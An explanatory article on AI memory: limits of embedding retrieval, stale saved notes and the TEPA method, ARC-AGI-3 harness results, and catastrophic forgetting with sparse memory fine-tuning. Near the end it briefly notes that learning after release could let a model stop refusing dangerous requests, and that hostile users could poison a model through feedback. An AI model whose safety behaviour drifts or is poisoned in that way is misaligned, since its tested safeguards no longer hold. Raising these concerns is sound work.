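| "Last month's rota went out late and two people complained" | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.94 |
| "The bakery now delivers on Wednesdays instead of Thursdays" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| "The oat milk comes from a new supplier" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

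The bakery note's score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36. If the software pastes in the two highest-scoring notes, the model receives the ones about Maya and an old complaint, and schedules the early shift for the wrong day. The embedding model is working correctly, since the complaint is closer in meaning to a request about rotas, but the complaint is useless for drawing one up.

With four notes, the software could paste in all of them. With ten thousand, the note about the bakery might rank three hundredth, too low to be included. A better remedy is to let the model write its own queries, as ChatGPT does. If it searches for "delivery days" before it starts on the rota, it will find the note at once. But the model needs a reason to search for deliveries, and that reason may be in the notes it hasn't searched yet.

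### The limits of one vector per document

Better training could improve the vectors, but a fixed number of dimensions also sets a mathematical limit on which documents they can retrieve together. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) derived one such limit in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They asked how many dimensions, *d*, the vectors need so that, in a store of *n* documents, every possible set of *k* can be retrieved by some request.

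Every wanted document should score higher than every unwanted one by a clear margin, written as 2γ. Given two different sets, the first must contain some document A that the second lacks, and the second some document B that the first lacks. A request for the first set has to score A above B by the margin, and a request for the second has to score B above A by the same margin. A short calculation shows that the vectors for these two requests must therefore be at least 2γ apart.

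This means one can draw a ball of radius γ around every request vector without any two balls overlapping. Since the vectors have length 1, all the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In *d* dimensions, the larger ball has (1 + 1/γ)^*d* times the volume of a small one, so there cannot be more requests than that. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* documents, then

C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*, and so *d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ).

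Weller and colleagues treated γ = 0.1 as roughly typical. At that value, each added dimension multiplies the limit by 11. For a million documents, 12 dimensions could be enough to retrieve any pair, but retrieving any set of 100 takes at least 425, and any set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

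These figures are minimums, and the practical requirement is higher. To estimate it, Weller and colleagues used no text and let an optimiser adjust the vectors directly until every pair of documents was retrievable. A hundred documents needed about 18 dimensions, while the formula gives 4. They fitted a curve to such results and extrapolated that 1,024 dimensions could handle about 4 million documents and 4,096 could handle about 250 million. A personal store of notes is far smaller, so the number of dimensions alone should not be an obstacle, at least for retrieving pairs.

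Real embedding models do much worse than the optimiser. The LIMIT test consists of 50,000 invented people, each with a short list of likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question has exactly two right answers, all drawn from the same 46 people in nearly every possible pairing. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right people into their top 100 results. In a smaller version with only those 46 people, the best model put fewer than 60% of the right ones in its top two. Training one model on similar examples raised the share of right people it placed in its top ten from near zero to only 2.8%, so the low scores were not simply due to an unfamiliar format.

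The theorem shows that some combinations can never be retrieved with vectors of a given size. On LIMIT, present models fail long before that point, on questions a child could answer from the same list. The optimiser needed only 12 dimensions for the 46 people, while the models had between 1,024 and 4,096, so their failures don't directly demonstrate the theorem. Their scores did improve with more dimensions, but something else must also be holding them back, as the paper acknowledges.

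Other kinds of search avoid this limit but have other weaknesses. BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, effectively gives each document one dimension per vocabulary word. It was almost perfect on LIMIT. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the likes with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. BM25 would not help the café owner, because the request for a rota and the note about the bakery share no important words. Models that keep several vectors per document did clearly better than those with one, but were still far from solving the test.

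The most accurate method was to have a language model read everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. This method has the same drawbacks as the long-context approach. Search systems therefore often find candidates with a method that needs little computation, then use a model that needs more to read and rerank them. The model can correct a bad order but cannot recover a note that the first search missed.

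### When a note stops being true

Retrieving a note can also make ChatGPT's response worse. In 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume, and it added a sign he had not asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay". ChatGPT explained, correctly, that he had mentioned being there before. In *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT's Memory*, Taylor (2026) describes how stale preferences and contradictions gradually made his results worse. In one case, a Kanye West quote in his custom instructions led ChatGPT to try to make a basic website feature "as dope as possible".

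Outdated notes are a harder problem than irrelevant ones because search is supposed to find them. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a stale note can still be highly relevant to the question. A better embedding model would retrieve both the old delivery day and the new one, leaving the language model with the same conflict as two contradictory messages in one long conversation.

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage such notes can do. Their main experiment used a scripted program in place of a language model, so that any difference in success would come from the memory. The program had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and it could keep notes on which tools had worked. The tasks came in four phases of 40. The right choices stayed much the same in the first two phases, were reversed in the third, and were restored in the fourth. The researchers did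 not tell the program when a phase ended. They repeated the experiment with 50 different random streams of tasks.

| Memory method | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keep every note (append-only) | 0.210 |
| Overwrite a note after each new success | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 0.796 |
| TEPA, which retires contradicted notes | 0.950 |

Without notes, the program used its default way of choosing and was right 30.9% of the time. With append-only memory, it did worse because it followed notes that had been reliable for 80 tasks but were now wrong. Overwriting did not help either, because the program replaced a note only when it had a new success to record, and it rarely succeeded while following the old note.

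TEPA files each note under a key, which says what the note is about, and counts how often later evidence supports or contradicts it. After *s* supporting and *f* contradicting results, the estimated chance that the note is still valid is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*s* + *f* + 2). TEPA retires the note if this falls below 0.3 after at least five results. That rule alone would be slow, since a note that had been right 20 times would survive the next 48 failures. TEPA also retires a note when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, which can happen after only three results. Retired notes go into an archive that the search skips but a person can still check, and TEPA can restore them if the old facts return. In the reversal, the program had a success rate of 0.950, failing about two of the 40 tasks, mostly at the start, before enough evidence had built up. With retirement switched off, its success rate fell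 to 0.211.

The results were almost the same when the program worked on real data files, with 0.203 for append-only memory, 0.298 for no memory and 0.950 for TEPA. TEPA helped less in another experiment, on changed user preferences. After the preferences were reversed, append-only memory scored 0.138, no memory 0.837 and an extended version of TEPA 0.872. Over all the phases, the extended version did no better than no memory, to within the margin of error. The current session already contained fresh feedback, so old notes had little to add, and good upkeep only kept them from doing harm.

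Zhou and colleagues also tried TEPA with a real language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on an existing test in which later facts replace earlier ones. With TEPA, the model answered 89% of simple questions correctly, compared with 58% with append-only memory. Always using the newest fact worked just as well, because the stream stated each new fact outright. When a question required combining several facts, accuracy with TEPA was only 4%. On a much longer stream of facts, the model got none right with TEPA and 35% right with append-only memory.

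The main weakness is the key. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys in these experiments, success after the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. The notes had a fixed format from which the software could read the subject, but people rarely speak in one. If the café owner says "we've started baking our own bread", the note about Wednesday deliveries becomes obsolete, although the remark mentions neither the bakery nor a day. So does the note that Maya starts early on Wednesdays to let the baker in. *STALE* (2026) introduced a test of whether models notice when a new remark implicitly cancels an old one. PACMI tries to solve this problem by recording which notes depend on which, so that a change to one triggers a check of the others.

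Researchers have studied this kind of upkeep less than storing and finding notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on what they have stored, and recorded which operations each work dealt with. A work could count under several operations.

| Operation | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 | 62% |
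| Writing it | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting it | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back its effects | 27 | 6% |

None of the works reported how often an agent recovered after its stored information had become corrupted, or what resources the recovery took. The survey covers only a sample of the literature, and its counts depend on judgement. But Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on governing, deleting and repairing stored information, so their sample probably understates the imbalance. The imbalance is also shrinking, as the share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

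According to ChatGPT's help page, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it everywhere it appears, including saved memories, the summary, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. If one copy remains, a background process that rereads old chats could in principle add the fact to memory again.

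### Scores on a test across many conversations

LongMemEval (2024) is an established test of this kind of memory. A system receives a long history of separate conversations between a user and an assistant and then answers questions about it. Chroma's *Context Rot* experiment took its chat histories from this test.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (August 2026) compared systems that all used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write the answers. Mem0, a widely used memory system, scored 59.4%, and a new one, StateMem, scored 65.6%. Putting the whole history in the context scored 66.6%. With a history of this length, the best notes did only about as well as no separate memory, though they needed far less text in the context.

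Other models benefit much more from selection. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) gave four open-weight models either the full history or various selections from it. None scored above 38% with the full history, but they scored between 41.6% and 57.6% with a hybrid selection method. The same selection can evidently help one model far more than another. When given only the most recent conversations, a LLaMA model scored only 7.6%, while a Mistral model scored 66.4%, its best result with any method.

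Some reported scores are much higher. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026), which examines how the grader and the answering model affect such results, lists a score of 95% that the software company Mastra reported in February for its own system. That score is not directly comparable with the others because the model and the grading were both different. LongMemEval is also easier than real use. As *STALE* notes, it mostly tests whether a system can recover information from the history, and seldom whether the system notices that an indirect remark has made earlier information out of date.

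### Whether good notes amount to learning

Some users think that saved notes are now almost as good as continuous learning. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that AGI must learn continuously and that current language models don't. Reece agrees that AGI must learn continuously but wrote in September 2026 that the models' memory is now so good that "it's almost indistinguishable from learning".

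*Or: When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a model finish each task by writing a few short notes that always stay in its context, and longer documentation that it can look up on demand. If a model with a million-token window reserved half of it for the current task and added 1,000 tokens of notes for each of ten tasks a day, the other half would fill up in 50 days. The essay suggests that by then the developer will have released a better model, which can take over the notes and compress them. With shorter notes, the same space would last over a year.

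On this view, notes have worked badly so far mainly because models have been bad at writing and using them. To write a useful note, a model has to work out what it has learned that a fresh copy of itself would not know. The fresh copy then has to recognise when the note doesn't apply. According to the essay, the model Kimi K2.5 always found a way to bring up an irrelevant note about an apple. Developers could train both abilities directly by having one copy write notes, giving those notes to a second copy with a mixture of similar and unrelated tasks, and rewarding the result, with a penalty for length. The essay includes no test of this method.

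That would probably improve the notes, and scores on OpenAI's own tests have already risen quickly. The arithmetic is more doubtful, since it allows for half a million tokens of notes always in the model's context, while Anthropic advises keeping an instruction file under 200 lines because models follow longer ones less reliably. The notes would also still have to stay true, and the TEPA results suggest that this is a separate problem from writing them well.

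The main objection is that a note can record a fact without building a skill. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a model that helped a researcher write one paper needs that paper in its context again to work on a follow-up. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* makes a comparison with driving. A driver who knows the basics can learn parallel parking without starting over, but developers have to retrain a model on what it already knew along with the new material.

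Facts and skills overlap. Codex stores procedures as well as facts, and a note telling an agent to run its tests before saving its work does change its behavior. But such instructions work because the model can already carry out every step. A note might stop Gemini from playing a chess move it has just called a blunder, but a whole file of chess advice would probably not make it a much stronger player, just as a learner driver gets more from ten attempts at parking than from reading a page about it.

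Optimists answer that a deployed model doesn't need to acquire skills, because each new model arrives with better ones. That works well for skills everyone wants, such as writing code, but less well for skills that matter to a single workplace. The next model's training would not normally include what one café's assistant had practised, so whatever that assistant had become good at would have to reach its successor as text.

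## ARC-AGI-3: one model scored with and without its earlier reasoning

Notes and search carry information from one conversation to the next. Within a single task, the harness also controls what a model keeps between steps. In 2026, a benchmark of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 made it possible to measure how much that matters. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. Testers ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses that differed in what they carried forward. At one setting, the model scored 38.6% with one harness and 98.4% with the other.

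### Games without instructions

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the designers also left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from outside the game would help little.

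Each game has several levels. The first introduces the basic rules and is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. Suppose, in an invented game, that clicking a red square on the first level rotates every piece a quarter turn. By the fourth level, the player may have to rotate the pieces before pushing one through a gap. A player who has forgotten what the red square does has to discover it again. When it launched the games in March, ARC Prize (2026) wrote that an agent must "carry what it learns forward across increasingly difficult levels."

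The scoring makes forgetting expensive. If the median tester who finished a level took *h* actions, and the model took *a*, then

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. Suppose a person needs 20 actions and the model needs the same 20 plus ten more to relearn a rule. It scores (20 ÷ 30)², or 44%, so ten wasted moves cost it more than half the credit. ARC Prize ends the attempt when the model has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more, with the fifth level of a five-level game worth five times as much as the first. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

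The foundation built 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for its official leaderboard, and another 55 for its annual competition. It describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. In March, every leading model scored below 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

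### What GPT-5.6 Sol lost after every move

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and it scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The company found this odd because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Its staff examined the games and concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the official harness, as they describe in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

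Before each move, the model worked out the rules and made a plan in private written reasoning. The harness discarded this reasoning after the move. At the next turn, the model could still see its past moves, the resulting grids and the brief notes in its replies. In the invented game, the record would show a click on a cell and the large grids before and after it. The model would have to compare the grids to work out again that red squares turn the pieces.

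The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 42 grids fill that space. The last level of one public game takes a person about 50 actions, so even an efficient player's first moves on that level would be gone before the end. The tutorial level would be gone long before that, which makes this rule particularly bad here, because the games teach their basic mechanics at the start. A bigger window has limited benefit, since OpenAI counts about one token per cell and a million tokens would hold about 244 grids.

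OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking in the conversation. Compaction summarises the older history instead of deleting it.

| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |

The model's weights were the same in both runs. With both settings on, it also wrote about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester, playing for the first time, scored 48%, which is still higher than Sol's score. OpenAI reports a single figure for the two settings together, so each setting's contribution is unknown.

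The 38.3% is not comparable with the 7.8% on the official leaderboard, because the games were different. For the same reason, it should not be compared with the 30.2% leaderboard score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* does. It is unclear which set of games is easier. The foundation's paper describes the public games as materially easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy says they are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's results in the official harness fit the paper's description.

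### How compaction works, and what a summary can lose

As in a long chat, compaction begins when the conversation reaches a set number of tokens. In a game, the summary ideally records the rules the model has worked out, what it has tried and what it was about to do. Play then continues from the current grid. When the context fills again, the model condenses the earlier summary along with the moves made since.

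Besides saving the early lessons, compaction leaves the model with a short text made up mostly of conclusions. With truncation, the context stays nearly full for most of a long game, and OpenAI notes that a fuller context can slightly impair performance. Chroma similarly found that models did better when given only the relevant parts of a chat history.

But the model has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. A sensible summary would leave out a small mark on the wall that does nothing on the second level. If the mark shows where a door opens on the fifth level, the model will no longer have a record of it. A summary may also omit failed attempts, so the model repeats them. Or it may record a guess based on two clicks as fact, and the model will no longer have the grids that could have corrected it.

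Repeated compaction increases the risk of losing details. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real losses are less random, because a rule the model uses on every level will probably survive, while a detail that matters only once is much more likely to be lost. In a game, the model can often recover a lost rule by testing it again, which takes a few actions.

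Another solution is to keep the whole record outside the context window. A team at Duke University built a harness in which the model writes Python code to search its own history, for example to find every click that changed more than a hundred cells. Nothing is deleted, but as with any form of retrieval, the model has to write the right search. The harness solved all three public games then available, in about as many actions as people take. A paper by Alexis Fox, one of the harness's developers, and co-authors later won first place in the paper track of the 2026 ARC Prize for this kind of approach.

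### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two ways. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the developer's own context features, in this case retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both sets of results on the semi-private games, shown here with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

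| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The gap between the harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium. In the standard harness, Astra scored much better when it reasoned more, perhaps because extra thinking before each move partly made up for the earlier reasoning it had lost. With the adapter, scores hardly changed with the effort setting. Those small differences don't mean much, because ARC Prize tests each setting only once and a single game is worth 1.8 points out of 100.

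More reasoning also made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and needed fewer model calls. Memory made them cheaper too. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort setting, the adapter run used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.66 times as fast. Including unsolved games would make the standard harness look worse simply because Astra got stuck more often with it.

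Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little or no private reasoning to retain, so most of the advantage must come from something else, such as better handling of the game's history or working-out that the model writes in its visible replies. The common explanation that Astra did well because it could see its earlier thoughts is therefore probably incomplete.

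Astra also seems to have been good at taking notes. ARC Prize observed that it reduced each unfamiliar game to a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Notes like these take far less space than a grid of 4,096 cells and should survive compaction well.

Later models show the same pattern. ARC Prize released its annual results on 4 December 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for both harnesses. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 with the adapter comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that does not name the harness. It is probably an adapter score, because the list's figures for the other three models match their adapter scores.

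| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |

With the adapters, the four models score within three points of one another, too close for the benchmark to separate them. In the standard harness, their scores span 31 points and their order changes, with Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable may write better notes for itself, or it may need fewer because it works out the rules again faster, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

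The top score was lower in the competition, which runs on its own private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The winning entries are open source and can run offline, so they cannot call a model like Astra over the internet. Nobody received the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

### Whether the score belongs to the model

OpenAI attributes the low scores partly to the test's engineering, and the comparison with people is a good argument for this. Human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning after each move gives them an advantage unrelated to their ability to work out a game. OpenAI also trains its models to reason in private messages that remain in the conversation, so the official harness ran Sol in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

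ARC Prize used a minimal harness because, it argued in its paper, a future AGI should not need outside help tailored to each new task. Early experiments had also shown that such help could be misleading. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that a harness developed on known games can contain solutions its designers have found, which may be useless elsewhere.

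*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a specialised harness called Schema. With Schema, the model writes the rules of each game as a computer program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. But the researchers reran every game on which Sol had scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result, so the figure is closer to a pass@2 than to the success rate of a single attempt.

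In response to OpenAI's experiment, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and that the developer did not create for ARC-AGI-3. That standard allows retained reasoning and compaction but excludes Schema. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly. The dispute was also partly about whether the July comparison had been equal, since the interface ARC Prize used for Sol may have lacked features that Anthropic's already had.

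The opposing view is that a score with the adapter reflects the developer's whole system. ARC Prize calls the retained reasoning state "opaque", so outsiders cannot check what it contains or how much it contributes to the score. A company that runs Astra in its own, simpler software may score closer to the standard result. Constantin also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Astra was scored with the adapter and Sol with the standard harness.

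That objection is correct, but the headline goes too far in claiming that the score came from the harness and not the model. At maximum effort in the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points higher than Sol's 7.8%. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 36 points. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, so the same kind of help benefited a weaker model much less. A general-purpose harness can preserve a good idea about a game, but the model still has to come up with it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which is sensible because the adapter score indicates what customers can get from the developer's system, while the standard score shows how well a model manages with only its own notes.

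### Memory that ends with the game

Retained reasoning lasts only until the game ends. The model starts the next game with an empty history and unchanged weights, so having played 54 games does not make it any better at the fifty-fifth. An assistant's saved notes, by contrast, would carry over to a new conversation. Human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session and could apply habits from earlier games to later ones.

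The games also avoid several difficulties that the café's assistant faces. A successful human attempt took a median of 8.1 minutes, so the model does not have to retain anything for weeks. Nearly everything in the history concerns the current puzzle, and the aim is always to win, which makes it easier to decide what belongs in a summary. ARC Prize acknowledges that the mechanics are deterministic and the goals closed-ended. A rule from the first level should still hold on the last, whereas a bakery can change its delivery day without notice.

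Near-perfect scores therefore show that the best systems can build up and use knowledge over a few hundred moves in a small, stable world. Measuring continual learning would require a different test, such as a long series of related games that checks whether playing the first nine helps the model solve the tenth in fewer actions.

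## Teaching a trained model new facts by changing its weights

Saved notes, retrieval and compaction all leave a model's weights unchanged. Developers can change a trained model's weights by fine-tuning it, which works the same way as the original training. In principle, they could fine-tune the café's assistant every night on that day's conversations, but they don't, mainly because of catastrophic forgetting.

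### How learning one task can undo another

Training works by gradient descent. For each example, the training software measures the model's error and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at that error changes as each weight changes. The software then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose a tiny model predicts how many staff a café needs in the morning. Its prediction is the sum of two weights, *a* and *m*, on Mondays and *a* alone on other days. Mondays need two people, and after training only on Mondays, the model has *a* = 1 and *m* = 1, so it correctly predicts two. The developer then trains it on Saturdays, which need three people. The model predicts one, which is two too few. With a step size of one half, the first training step adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to *a* and leaves *m* unchanged, because *m* doesn't affect the Saturday prediction.

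| Stage of training | *a* | *m* | Monday (needs 2) | Saturday (needs 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Mondays only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After one Saturday step | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After many Saturday steps | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After alternating between the two | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The step that improves Saturday's prediction spoils Monday's, because both depend on *a*. This is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in small neural networks in 1989. The model can fit both tasks, as the last row shows, but nothing in the Saturday data would lead the software to lower *m*.

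For a small step, the damage follows a simple rule:

change in old prediction = step size × shortfall on new task × overlap

The overlap measures how much the two predictions depend on the same weights. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of their gradients, which here is 1. If Saturday's prediction had used a separate weight, the overlap would have been 0 and Monday's prediction would have stayed correct. In a model such as Llama 3.1 70B, every token passes through nearly all the weights, so new training could disturb earlier learning in many places.

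### Other obstacles to training every day

The café owner mentions the new delivery day in only one sentence, which is very little to train on. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that such data is also narrow, so repeated updates are more likely to damage the model's general abilities.

The software also cannot reliably identify what is worth learning. A customer may be mistaken, joking or malicious. The publication Transformer notes that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily train a model to be racist. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that existing methods still depend on people to prepare the training data. To learn as people do, a system would have to gather its own examples and identify the problem it was trying to solve.

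A network trained for a long time on one task after another can also lose its ability to learn new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this as forgetting in reverse, since old learning interferes with new. Researchers can reduce the problem with common techniques that keep a network's internal values and weights from growing too large. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. This algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network always has some fresh ones.

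A more practical objection is that separate weights for each customer would require more hardware. Private copies of Llama 3.1 70B for a thousand cafés would need 140 terabytes. When customers share one set of weights, the chips can also read each weight once and use it for many customers' requests at the same time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, points out that separate weights for each user would end that saving.

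Finally, developers test a model for safety before releasing it, and the results apply to the weights they tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January that those tests might no longer be valid if a model kept learning after release. A keynote talk by the researcher Stephanie Chan, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), makes the same point about alignment methods, many of which assume a single fixed model. The overhang essay gives the example of a model that reliably refuses a dangerous request but might stop doing so once it has learned to categorise the request differently.

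### Updating 500 memory slots out of a million

Lin and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, tried to limit forgetting by reducing the overlap between the weights that store different facts. If each fact occupied its own small set of weights, the software could update that set and leave the rest unchanged.

Lin and colleagues used a model with a memory layer. An ordinary transformer layer consists of attention followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately and stores much of the model's knowledge. In the 12th of their model's 22 layers, they replaced the feed-forward network with a table of one million slots, each with a key and a value. Each of the memory layer's four heads compares a token's query with the keys, takes the 32 best matches, and adds up their values in proportion to how well they match. This resembles attention,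 except that the keys and values are weights set by training and do not come from the context. Each token uses at most 128 slots, or about 0.013% of the table.

Updating every slot that a new fact uses would still cause forgetting, since some of those slots help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore borrowed a formula from document search called TF-IDF, which picks out words that are frequent in one document but rare elsewhere. They first recorded which slots the model used on 1,000 batches of ordinary training text. For each new batch, they then calculated

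score of a slot = (its share of this batch's lookups) × log(1,001 ÷ (1 + number of ordinary batches that used it))

A slot that appeared in all 1,000 ordinary batches scores zero, however often the model uses it for the new fact. A slot that appeared in none of them scores ten times as high as one that appeared in half, if the model uses both equally often for the new fact. The software updates only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots, leaving the keys and the rest of the model fixed.

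They compared this method with two others. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a matrix of 2,048 by 8,192 numbers, it learns two thin matrices, one of 2,048 by *r* and one of *r* by 8,192, and adds their product to the original. When *r*, the rank, is 32, the two thin matrices contain about 328,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full one. Transformer likens an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for a small change but not for turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

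The models had 1.3 billion weights apart from the memory table. Each had to learn 1,000 facts from the quiz collection TriviaQA, one after another. The researchers wrote each fact as a statement and produced 64 paraphrases of it to get enough examples. They tested each model on the facts it had just learned and on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions it had not trained on. The score, F1, measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

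| Method | Score on the new facts | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | above 0.7 | 89% |
| LoRA | above 0.7 | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | above 0.7 | 11% |

The methods learned about equally well, but full fine-tuning destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to answer the other questions. That ability was small to begin with. When Lin and colleagues trained the ordinary model so gently that it learned nothing, it scored only 0.14 on NaturalQuestions and 0.36 on the TriviaQA facts, which are probably its starting scores. A stronger model might lose a smaller share of its ability.

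The results in the table also come from using the optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into steps) that suited each method best. The sparse method used a simpler one. When the researchers used this simpler optimizer for LoRA and full fine-tuning, both methods forgot less but also learned less. LoRA's best score on the new facts was 0.58, with 0.09 on NaturalQuestions. Full fine-tuning reached 0.65 on the new facts but only 0.01 on NaturalQuestions. Neither could learn as much as the sparse method while forgetting as little.

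Most of the benefit came from choosing which slots to update. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot the new facts used, the model forgot more without learning more. When they fine-tuned the whole memory model, it forgot far more. They also looked at where individual facts were stored, such as the fact that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. All the paraphrases of this fact and the question about it shared 169 slots, but updating just 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

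The sparse method also worked on longer material. In a second experiment, the models were trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, one at a time, and answered 100 questions about them. The other methods matched the sparse method's score but caused the models to forget more of what they had learned before.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removed one practical difficulty by adding memory layers to models that had been trained without them. Sparse updates again caused little forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught the models little and made them much worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

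A thousand quiz facts are a small part of what an assistant would have to learn in a year at work, and a search tool could have looked them up. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this. Their goal is agents that improve at coding through experience, where it is less clear what to search for, but they have tested the method only on facts.

### Replaying old data

The oldest remedy for forgetting, called replay, is to mix old examples with the new ones. In the café model, a developer who alternates between Monday and Saturday examples eventually reaches *a* = 3 and *m* = −1, because each Monday step corrects the damage from the Saturday step before it. Hassabis's DQN program used replay, and developers of language models still use it when they mix older text into later training.

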